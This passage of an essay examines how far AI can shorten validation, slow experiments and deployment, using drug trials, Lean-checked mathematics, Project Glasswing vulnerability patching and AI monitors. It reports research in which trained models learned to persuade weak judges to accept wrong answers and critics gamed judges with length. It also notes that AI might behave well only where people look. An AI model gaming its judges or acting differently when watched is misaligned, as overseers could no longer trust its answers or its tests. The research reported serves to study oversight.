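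Style can also mislead human judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that tricks such as jargon and extra length moved verdicts on detective stories 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. They used only tricks that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect may be smaller in typical debates. However, AI systems trained to win debates might learn such tricks.

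In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve coding and logic problems and another criticise its answers. This helped a weaker AI judge in three of five pairings of models. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable. In the three pairings where criticism helped, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Companies could test for both conditions before relying on a critic, at least on problems with known answers.

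Debate can also improve training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on maths problems, with a weaker model judging which answers to reward. Without a critic, the model learned to persuade the judge to accept wrong answers, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the researchers trained the model on the correct answers.

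However, the critic also learned to exploit the judge by writing at length, until Kenton and colleagues limited it to 150 words. They could tell whether this worked because they had the correct answers. Developers who used debate to train an AI on a question such as "how worrying is this experiment?" would have no correct answers to check against.

Bowkis and colleagues see two further problems with using scalable oversight for an overall safety assessment. First, some of the smaller questions that the assessment is broken into will still be fuzzy, such as how much we can learn about a much more capable model from an experiment on a deliberately flawed one. Second, existing methods mostly combine answers as steps in a logical argument, but a safety assessment has to combine probabilities whose errors are correlated. Breaking up the assessment still helps if each part is easier to judge than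 the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

### Training on checkable tasks

Developers could instead train AI on tasks they can check and rely on the skill carrying over to tasks they can't. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI meant to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. Its developers might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests don't measure honesty well, the AI may become very good at predicting a flawed measure, and its developers may not notice.

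Carlsmith suggests studying how far an AI's skills carry over to harder problems. Researchers could train an AI on problems of difficulty 1, test it at difficulty 2, and use the result to estimate how it will do at difficulty 3, where they can't check its answers. This is useful evidence if nothing important changes between levels 2 and 3, and if the AI isn't deliberately behaving well where it expects people to look.

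A correct answer may not show that a model has the intended skill. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines solutions to advanced science problems in which models took shortcuts. For example, a model could find a solution numerically, by narrowing down a range, when the problem was meant to test mathematical analysis. Every step was valid, so a search for faulty steps would have found nothing. AI judges looking for shortcuts tended to miss them on problems that were too hard for the judges to solve.

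### Where formal proof applies

Proof can remove some of these doubts. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes formal analyses of debate in which an efficient checking procedure can catch a wrong claim using only a few human judgements. AI can already produce machine-checked mathematics, so it may well find stronger guarantees of this kind.

Such a proof depends on its assumptions. If it assumes people answer the few remaining questions correctly, somebody has to check whether they do. A proof about software can be more complete, because the property may be easy to define. For example, a developer might prove that an agent's program can't send data outside a closed environment, provided the hardware works as described. That would make the agent safer to use whatever its intentions, but it wouldn't show that the agent is honest.

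### What better AI could and couldn't fix

A thousand capable AI researchers could remove much of the delay in validation. They could repeat every important study, trace which results depend on the same dataset or assumption, and develop methods that fail in different ways. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having agents condense a large body of research into a few new, highly informative studies. People could then read those few instead of thousands. To measure how much was lost, a separate agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone.

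Agents could also help measure how well the checking works. Bowkis and colleagues propose that one team hide errors in a collection of research papers while another tries to find them with AI help. They also suggest using recently completed research that a model hasn't seen, or questions that specialists can answer but others can't. In each case somebody knows the right answer, so researchers can compare oversight methods directly.

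More analysis can't directly show how a new model will act in a dangerous situation that nobody has observed, because there is no observed behavior to check predictions against. It can help only indirectly, for instance through more realistic simulations or better tools for reading a model's intentions. Researchers would have to test such a tool on models whose intentions they already know, then judge whether it also works on a more capable model whose intentions they don't know.

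In four incidents during hacking tests, a misconfiguration connected Claude to the open internet, though it believed it was in a simulation, or at least had been told so. Anthropic then searched its records for similar cases and had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. The search found no others as serious. People could hardly have read that many transcripts, but the search could find only incidents that had already happened. Because Claude had been told it was in a simulation, even the four incidents don't show what it would do if it knew that people could get hurt.

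The missing evidence matters less if companies take smaller steps. They can release a model only slightly more capable than the last one, limit what it can do at first, and give it more freedom as they gain experience with it. Gaining that experience takes time, even if AI can analyse it quickly.

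## Experiments and trials that take a fixed time, and the evidence from science

Drug developers have faced this kind of wait for decades, because they have to give a drug to patients for a year to learn what it does over a year. AI has already shortened the early stages of their work, so their experience gives some idea of how much time AI saves when a later stage takes a fixed time.

### One drug from target to approval

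Drug development starts with a target, usually a protein involved in a disease. Chemists look for molecules that act on it, test the most promising ones in cells and animals, and pick a candidate for human trials. Phase I trials check whether people tolerate the drug, often in healthy volunteers. Phase II trials try it on a small number of patients, and phase III trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group. A regulator then decides whether doctors may prescribe it.

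Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis. The drug's developer, the biotechnology company Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose the target (a protein called TNIK), design the molecule and predict the trials' outcomes (Insilico Medicine, 2026). According to McTiernan's *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial* (2026), no drug with AI involved in all three steps had reached phase III before.

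| Stage | People | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Target to candidate | None | About 18 months from the end of 2019 |
| Phase I | 78 healthy volunteers, plus a separate trial in China | One or more doses under observation |
| Phase IIa | 71 patients at 22 sites | 12 weeks of treatment, results in June 2025 |
| Phase III | 320 patients at 47 centres | First dose in September 2026, 52 weeks of treatment, results due in December 2029 |
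| Approval | None | Application due in March 2030, decision due in September 2030 |

The 18-month figure comes from *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, the paper that described the discovery. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*, a review of the field, puts the usual time for this stage at three to five years, and Insilico puts it at two and a half to four years. The later dates are the company's plan, reported in Proffitt's *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026). Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that once a company has a candidate, "you're moving with the speed of traffic".

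If the plan holds, rentosertib will have taken ten years and nine months from target to approval. At the usual pace of early research it would have taken about 12 to 14 years, so AI will have made the whole process 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast. Choosing the molecule instantly would have saved only another 18 months.

Only 12 months of the remaining time are strictly fixed, though, because the drug has to be given for a year. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first phase III dose on 9 September, and approval is planned for 48 months after that. Recruiting patients takes the first 26 months, and the last patient to join then needs the full year of treatment. The plan allows about a month for initial results, three more to apply for approval and six for the regulator to decide.

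Recruitment is slow because each centre will enrol, on average, one patient every four months. Doubling the number of centres could in principle halve the recruitment time and bring approval forward by 13 months, if there are enough patients and doctors. AI might help by searching medical records for people who qualify, but the company would still have to pay for and staff the extra centres.

The earlier stages look similar. More than five years passed between the choice of a candidate, in about mid-2021, and the first phase III dose. No patient in the phase IIa trial took the drug for more than 12 weeks of that time.

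### Faster discovery and the success rate

The phase IIa trial mainly tested safety, but it also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a full breath. After 12 weeks, patients who took 60 milligrams once a day had gained 98.4 millilitres on average, while those on a placebo had lost 20.3. A change of about 80 millilitres is enough to matter to a patient. But *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, which reports these results, lists only 18 patients in each of the three drug groups. In groups that small, a few unusual patients can shift the average a lot, so the company still needs a larger and longer trial.

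Insilico made the same point in *AI Meets IPF*, its account of the phase IIa results, writing that faster discovery doesn't matter if the drugs then fail in trials. At that time, no drug from AI-based discovery had made it through all its trials to approval. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials are never approved. It is too early to tell from Insilico's own record whether AI improves those odds. The company has chosen 31 candidates and has permission to test 13 of them in people, but only rentosertib has reached phase III.

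If AI produced ten times as many drug candidates with the same success rate, developers would need ten times as many patients and trial centres to test them all. If AI instead raised the success rate from one in ten to two in ten, the same trials would yield twice as many approved drugs. Raising the success rate is a more promising way for AI to help than speed alone. The AI 2027 forecasters similarly argue that choosing better experiments can get around a slow step.

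Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicts that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. If every drug had to go ten times as fast, rentosertib would have had to get from target to approval in about 13 months, but its phase III treatment alone takes 12. But the prediction is about the whole field, so it could still come true if many more projects ran at once and more of them succeeded. Discoveries that build on the results of earlier trials would be the hardest to speed up.

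### A laboratory that produces data in a day

Trials in people are an extreme case, and laboratory work can often go faster. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists what currently slows laboratory work. A grant takes 12 to 18 months from application to award. Breeding mice with the right genes takes many months, and some show signs of disease only when they are old. Ethics committees have to approve work on people and animals.

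Blekhman's main example is Capable, a San Francisco company that says its laboratory can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. AI designs the drugs in one of the laboratory's six modules. The others provide computing infrastructure, make the molecules, check their quality and test them in cells and mice. To finish in a day, Capable built its own animal facility, got its protocols approved in advance, and kept vets and researchers on standby.

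Blekhman concludes that the speed-up came from reorganising the laboratory, not from AI. That is true of the 24 hours, but keeping vets on standby would make little sense if designing the next molecule took weeks. The case also shows that some steps are slow only because nobody had a good reason to pay for faster ones. Approval in advance is especially useful because a committee can review a type of experiment once and researchers can then run it many times. The 24 hours still yield only early data, and the laboratory cannot speed up the appearance of a side effect that takes six months to develop in a mouse.

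Even a fast laboratory can't test every idea. A reader of Blekhman's essay pointed out that as AI proposes more candidates, a smaller share will be tested, so the ranking of candidates matters more. They suggested testing two or three low-ranked candidates alongside the best ones, to check whether the ranking predicts anything. A safety team with more ideas than computing power could likewise run a few of its low-ranked experiments alongside the best ones.

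The same reader noticed that a laboratory had changed an experiment proposed by Robin, an AI system from the nonprofit FutureHouse. Robin had suggested cells taken directly from the retina, but the laboratory used a standard cell line because it was quicker and easier to get. Such substitutions save time, but somebody has to judge whether the result still answers the original question.

### Mathematics, where a computer can do the checking

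Mathematicians don't have to wait for results from patients or mice. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy guesses that AI could help with 90% of what slows down pure mathematics but only 30% of what slows down commercial aviation, where companies have to build prototypes, fly them for thousands of hours and convince regulators. By Amdahl's law, AI could then speed up mathematics by at most 10 times and aviation by at most 1.4 times. The percentages are illustrative, but recent events in mathematics fit the general pattern.

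On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an internal model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing power as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive chatbot service.

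OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two used a construction that depended on it. This is a small example of the shared errors that people worry about in AI-written safety research.

About 45% of the manuscripts included code in Lean, a language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step. None of the three withdrawn papers included any. Lean would have rejected a step that relied on the wrong sign.

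Until recently, translating a proof into a language that a computer can check took so much work that mathematicians rarely did it. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that translating the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. The result had about 500,000 lines. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced 13 million lines in 11 days for Fermat's Last Theorem. The line counts aren't comparable, since AI-written proofs can be wordy. In another 2026 project, an AI-written proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions was later cut from 500,000 lines to about 200,000. But a job that used to take years now takes days or weeks, and the checking itself needs no human judgement.

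### What a proof checker leaves to people

A proof checker confirms that a formal statement follows from the rules of mathematics, but not that the statement is the one people care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, illustrates this with a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The faulty version also allows zero, so it is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any attempted proof of the faulty version, but it accepts the version as a properly written statement.

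A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose someone wants to prove that a program never leaks data, but accidentally defines "leak" so narrowly that nothing counts as one. The proof would be valid but give little assurance that the data is safe.

Comparing the two statements is usually easy for a mathematician who knows Lean, but some statements depend on many definitions. The AI company Axiom produced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. The strongest evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem, since a wrong definition would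 probably have made the theorem false.

People also have to compare the formal statement with its paper. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main result. For instance, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume the code covered the conjecture.

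Somebody then has to run the check. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean can also have faults, and its developers have had to fix one that affected the soundness of its checks.

Checking a theorem does not explain why it is true or what it is good for. OpenAI plans to fund workshops and conferences on understanding major results produced by AI. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports large-scale translation of mathematics into code, but warns that rushing it would probably cause lasting damage.

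The manuscripts also show how AI can overload peer review, in which specialists read a paper before a journal accepts it. If one referee spent 40 hours on each of the 722 papers, that would take about 29,000 hours, or 16 years of full-time work. Many journals ask for two or more referees. Blekhman reports that in biomedical science, just finding willing reviewers now takes months, and revisions can take years. Lean can reduce the load considerably. For about 250 of the OpenAI theorems, the code states the main result, so a referee could check the statement and leave the proof to the computer. For the other papers, somebody must read the argument, or an AI must first translate it into Lean.

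### Where safety research has to wait

AI safety research depends on slow experiments more than mathematics does but less than medicine does. Most of its experiments run on computers, but some still take a long time.

Training a large model can take weeks or months. More chips shorten the run only up to a point, because each update to the model starts from the result of the previous one. A researcher who wants to know whether a change early in training makes the finished model more honest has to wait for the run to end or rely on results from a smaller model that trains faster.

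A shortage of computing power also delays experiments, but this delay has no fixed length, and a company could end it by buying more chips or giving the safety team a larger share of the ones it has. Until then, agents that propose ten times as many experiments mostly make the queue longer.

Studies of how AI affects its users are the closest to clinical trials. To find out whether people who confide in a chatbot every day have fewer friends after six months, a company has to follow them for six months, even if AI does all the interviews and analysis.

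### Rare failures and the rule of three

Some failures are so rare that developers may see them only when millions of people use a model. Before release, testers can estimate how many trials they would need to rule out a given failure rate.

Suppose a model fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−pn) to 0.05 gives pn = 2.996, so the bound is approximately

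p = 3/n

By what statisticians call the rule of three, the true failure rate could still be as high as one in a thousand after 3,000 trials without a failure. Ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if there is one failure.

The rule also applies to drugs. In the phase IIa trial, none of the 18 patients on the highest dose of rentosertib had a serious side effect that the investigators attributed to the drug. With so few patients, the exact formula is more accurate than the approximation and gives an upper bound of 15% on the rate of such side effects. Even if all 320 phase III patients took the drug and none had such a side effect, the bound would still be 0.9%.

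A one-in-a-million failure can matter a great deal for an AI model. A chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day would fail this way about 100 times a day.

A thousand copies of a model can finish three million one-minute conversations in 50 hours. If each trial were instead an eight-hour agent task, the same thousand copies would need about 1,000 days. Ten thousand copies would need about 100 days, using the same total amount of computation.

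The trials also have to be independent, and test conversations often aren't. If testers run 1,000 prompts 3,000 times each, and failure depends mostly on the prompt, they have evidence on only 1,000 situations, not three million. The upper bound on the failure rate is then closer to 0.3% than to one in a million. Testers need many different prompts, and these have to resemble what real users do.

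If an automated grader misses half of the failures, the number of trials needed doubles to six million. If it also wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand, people will have to review 6,000 false alarms, which takes 500 hours at five minutes each.

Instead of sampling at random, testers can look for failures where they expect them, as red teams do, and may find a one-in-a-million fault after a few hundred attempts. This is usually the better way to find faults to fix. But if they find none, they can't use the rule of three to estimate how often the model would fail in ordinary use, because their attempts weren't a sample of ordinary use.

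### Ways to shorten the wait

Running more trials at once is the simplest remedy, and it works well for rare failures and slow recruitment, but it doesn't help with effects that build up over time. A trial of 320 patients for a year and one of 3,840 patients for a month both give 320 patient-years of treatment, but the shorter trial could not detect a side effect that starts in the eleventh month. Likewise, a study of a million people who use a chatbot for a week can't show what happens to someone who uses it for a year.

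Early indicators can shorten that kind of wait, and the phase III trial of rentosertib already relies on one. Patients with lung fibrosis mostly want to live longer and breathe more easily, but a trial that waited for enough deaths to show a difference could take much longer than a year. The rentosertib trial instead measures how fast patients lose lung capacity. McTiernan calls this the standard measure for approving drugs for the disease, and notes that the trial resembles the one that supported another drug's US approval in October 2025.

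AI researchers could look for similar indicators, such as changes in how people talk to a chatbot in the second week that predict how they will be doing in the sixth month. Finding them would take a few six-month studies, but later studies could be much shorter. An indicator can still mislead if a product improves it without improving the outcome it is meant to predict. Stand-in measures of alignment have the same problem.

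Simulation could save even more time, but it has worked best where people had already collected a lot of data. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's AI system, predicts the shape of a protein in seconds, but it learned from structures that Duraisamy estimates took doctoral students a combined 100,000 years to work out. Duraisamy adds that AI weather forecasts depend on more than 50 years of work on simulators and measurements. Insilico has software that predicts the outcome of clinical trials, but the company is still running a conventional 52-week trial.

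Developers can build simulated users from billions of real conversations, so the simulations may predict well what people will type next. Developers have much less data on how months of use change people's lives. Simulated users are therefore more trustworthy for finding rare harmful answers than for predicting loneliness six months later.

An AI company may replace its model several times during a one-year study, a problem that drug developers mostly avoid. Rentosertib, for example, is the same molecule in phase III as it was in phase I. Some findings will carry over from one AI model to the next, especially those about people's habits rather than a particular model's mistakes. For the rest, researchers would have to repeat at least part of the study on the new model or show that the differences between the models don't affect the result.

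## Putting fixes into use and the evidence from computer security

Even a fully tested fix protects nobody until people use it. Computer security is a good field for studying how fixes are put into use, because in 2026 AI made it easy to find vulnerabilities (software flaws that attackers can exploit), but people still had to do most of the later work.

### From a suspected flaw to an installed fix

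Finding a possible flaw is the first of six steps. Somebody then has to confirm it, usually by reproducing it, and report it privately to the program's maintainers, the people who look after its code. Maintainers of open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse, are often volunteers. The maintainers write a patch, a change that removes the flaw, and include it in a new release. Finally, users have to install the release.

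A report of a security flaw stays private at first so that attackers don't learn about the flaw before a fix exists. By convention, researchers publish the details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one appears sooner. More thinking can't shorten this wait, because its purpose is to give people time to update. But the wait is getting riskier. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack.

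A fix that hasn't reached users can reveal the flaw it repairs. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, discusses flaws that developers have fixed in a project's main code but not in a released version. Anyone who compares the two can see what is wrong with the released version.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to find flaws in important software before attackers with similar AI could. About 50 partner organisations used Claude Mythos Preview to search their own code. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about a month, and several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Outsiders can't tell how many of these flaws the partners have fixed.

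Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. According to its running totals, by 22 May it had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities to maintainers, who had patched 97 (6%). Of these, 530 were of high or critical severity, and maintainers had patched 75 of them (14%). Anthropic had confirmed another 827 serious flaws that it had not yet reported.

The totals were low partly because most reports were recent and still within the 90 days. Anthropic may also have missed fixes that maintainers released without an announcement. Maintainers were also short of time, and some asked Anthropic to slow down so that they could keep up. A popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week, according to an estimate in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), and some projects now get hundreds at once.

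Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but the true average is probably longer. Of the serious flaws it had reported, 86% were still open, and the average presumably includes only those already patched. The reports were a few months old at most, so a flaw that takes a year to fix couldn't yet be included.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) welcomed the discovery of the flaws but found it strange that almost none of them had a patch. He thought there was "something fishy about the data" and called Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem.

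That criticism still applies to the partners' 10,000 flaws. For flaws in open-source software, Anthropic publishes a ledger with a digital fingerprint of each one it has reported or plans to report. When the private period ends, it publishes the details, and anyone can check them against the fingerprint to see whether Anthropic has changed the finding. Until the details are published, outsiders can't judge whether the flaw is serious.

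### Patches by the autumn

The November totals come from Anthropic (2026), which tracks the open-source flaws on a public dashboard.

| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

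Between the two dates, reported flaws grew by about 150 a week and patches by about 23. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the 4,458 flaws still open, though some will turn out to be false alarms or not worth fixing. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 421 patches on the dashboard in early September. Maintainers therefore patched 20 to 27 flaws a week both before and after that count, so they had not sped up much.

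Many of the reports were again recent. Garrity's September figures imply that the ledger then held about 2,300 flaws that Anthropic had reported, including those with fixes. If the ledger was complete, maintainers received more than half of the 5,087 reports in about the ten weeks before 2 November. But even if every patch was for an older report, maintainers had fixed at most 27% of the older flaws.

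VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower total of 217 fixes, only 15 more than in September. The German site KIberblick explains in *Glasswing* (2026) that the two totals count different things. The 217 are ledger entries with the status "fixed", while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. The larger number better measures how many flaws have a patch.

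The number of duplicates jumped from 2 to 1,670. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines duplicates as flaws that Anthropic had listed twice, but VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, also took the jump as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. Garrity's count is better evidence for VulnCheck's worry, because it shows that maintainers had patched 18 of the published flaws before Anthropic reported them.

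The delay may have done little harm so far. VulnCheck knew of attacks using only two of the 442 published flaws it credited to Anthropic. That count excludes flaws not yet published, which are the most likely to lack a patch.

### Confirming the flaws

By November, outside security firms had reviewed about one in six of Anthropic's candidates and judged 94.2% of these valid. "Valid" includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, so the high rate doesn't show that Anthropic could skip the review and send everything to maintainers.

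Maintainers apply a stricter standard than Claude. Of the flaws that both had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities, rated six as minor and had yet to assess the other nine. Since 26 October, curl's maintainers have accepted reports of low and medium severity only in public, because they were getting too many.

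Anthropic has nonetheless started to offer unreviewed reports to projects that sign up for them. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026) explained that the company still had too few people to validate its findings. *OSS Scanner* (Anthropic, 2026) recommends the service to projects that already keep up with confirmed reports, so it does little for those with the longest queues of reports.

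GitHub and Microsoft took the opposite approach in a pilot that cut thousands of AI findings down to 99 checked reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). KIberblick's own small scanning project also checks each flaw before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. Those projects may have been easier to work with than Anthropic's 680, but careful checking probably helped.

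### Letting AI write the patches

Companies have used AI to patch their own code at some scale. In the first three weeks of an Anthropic security tool, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes much of this speed to companies being able to change their own code without going through volunteers and private reports.

Harder flaws still cause trouble. In a test described in 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 tried to patch six recently published flaws, each of which needed changes in several places. After excluding 400 attempts that looked like cheating, the researchers analysed 6,080 patches:

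- 26% removed the flaw and did no other damage.
- 20.1% removed the flaw but changed something else, for instance by rejecting valid input.
- 53.9% left the flaw open, added a new one, or both.

Carefully vetted guidance raised the share of clean patches only to 31%, and wrong guidance cut it to 15%. More than a third of the patches that removed the flaw were still fragile, because they blocked the known route to dangerous code but left the code in place.

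Each attempt cost between $2 and $3, and about one patch in four was clean, so a clean patch cost roughly $10 on average. The hard part is identifying the clean ones. 1Password notes that this takes real effort, and its cost figures leave that effort out.

The test probably underestimates what AI can do with ordinary flaws, because 1Password chose difficult ones and ran the models at default settings. Some readers thought better tools would have improved the results. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* found steady progress on 63 flaws, 33 of which an agent from 2025 had patched correctly. The researchers still had to inspect patches by hand, because a patch can pass every automated check without fixing the flaw.

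By November, AI-written patches had not closed the gap in open-source software. A thousand capable AI researchers could probably check all 37,966 candidates within weeks and draft a patch for each real flaw. They could test the patches far more thoroughly than volunteers can. The maintainers would still have to decide which patches to accept and would be responsible for that code for years.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces $35 million in Claude credits for securing open-source software, after earlier direct donations of $4 million. The credits pay for more AI work, which can help maintainers sort reports, but not for maintainers' own time.

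### When a patch breaks something

Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once maintainers have released a fix, even if few people have installed it. Careful organisations test a patch before installing it everywhere, because a patch can break systems that depend on the old code.

In November 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had three days of disruption on NSANet, which its staff use to exchange classified information. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed patches to PHP, a common programming language. He said the patching "has caused some of these systems to not come back up" (Matishak, 2026, *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*). According to CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*, several other sources gave the same explanation.

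On the first day, the NSA staggered arrivals and then closed its campus to most employees. It's unclear how much haste contributed to the interruptions. The NSA described the work as scheduled routine maintenance and said its most important capabilities kept running. *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) reports that it was not known whether AI had found the flaw that the patches were meant to fix.

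The outage does show what an organisation risks as patches become more frequent. Suppose one patch in 200 takes down an important system. An organisation that installs 10 patches a month can expect such a failure every 20 months, but one that installs 100 a month can expect it every two months. It could install each patch on a few machines first and watch them for several days, but the other machines would stay open to attack in the meantime. AI could help by testing patches on a copy of the network, if the copy is close enough to the real one.

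### Replacing cryptography

Deployment takes longest when everyone has to change the same thing. Large quantum computers could break much of the cryptography that protects online communication, so the US standards agency, NIST, published replacements in 2024. Two of these post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on hard mathematical problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

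On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published new results on lattice cryptography, with computer-checked proofs. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that unreleased Claude models found the results. The most prominent is a quantum attack on some of the lattice problems that the standards rely on. Scaling up the standards would increase their protection against quantum attacks much more slowly than cryptographers had believed.

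CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, came out the same day because Anthropic had shown several of them the results two weeks earlier. They concluded that the new attack needs vastly more computation than known attacks against the current standards. They expected someone to improve it soon, but advised organisations to keep moving to those standards, since quantum computers could break the old systems far more easily. On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards.

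A first expert assessment and an official response therefore took 17 days after Anthropic shared the results. Computer-checked proofs made this easier because the experts could focus on what the results meant for systems in use.

The replacement itself takes years. Both ends of a connection have to support the new method, and some old devices will never get an update. *Days after Anthropic's cryptography breakthrough* (Shao, 2026) reports that the NSA urged operators of national security systems on 2 December to upgrade faster. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight technology companies backed the US government's call.

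Three days later, Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. These weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice results and don't affect the post-quantum standards. Both companies had expected to need several years to finish moving their own systems to those standards. They now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems done earlier.

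Much of the original delay seems to have been a matter of priorities. Both companies had skilled engineers and some of the best AI all along, and they cut years to months once they had a stronger reason to hurry. However, they control their own systems. A hospital with 15-year-old equipment may have to wait for the manufacturer, and a bank has to stay compatible with its customers. No upgrade can protect messages that somebody has already copied and stored to decrypt later.

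### Putting AI safeguards into use

New safeguards for AI models go through similar steps. Suppose a safety team has built a monitor, a second model that reads an agent's actions and stops dangerous ones. Engineers have to connect it to every product and internal tool, and they can easily miss one, as Anthropic did with its biological-weapons filters.

The company also has to test for side effects. If the monitor checks 100 million conversations a day and wrongly stops one in a thousand, it will interrupt 100,000 harmless conversations daily. Running the monitor also costs money. If it uses 5% as much computing power as the model it checks, the company would spend another $50 million for every $1 billion it spends on running that model.

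A new training method can be harder to introduce than a software patch. A patch often changes a few lines, but retraining can change any part of a model's behaviour, so the company has to repeat many of its tests. It may also have to adapt the method to its own models, as the weak-to-strong method's failure on Claude Sonnet 4 suggests.

Other developers then have to repeat much of this work for their own models and systems. AI agents could speed this up a lot, because most of it is coding and experiments. Each developer would still need to use the computing power and accept the side effects, and may prefer not to unless a law or agreement requires it.

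CIRG recommends designing cryptographic systems so that one method can quickly replace another. An AI company could likewise build its products so that engineers can swap a monitor without rebuilding everything around it. That takes work in advance, but it would shorten every later deployment.

AI companies have a big advantage over open-source maintainers because they run most of their models on their own servers. They can change a model or its filters centrally, and users have nothing to install. Mozilla is in a similar position because its Firefox browser normally updates itself, and it fixed 271 flaws found with Mythos Preview in a single version. A company with a hosted model can also try a change on 1% of its traffic and reverse it within minutes if something breaks. Deployment could therefore take days instead of the months it takes for ordinary software, although business customers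 may ask to keep an old version that their products depend on.

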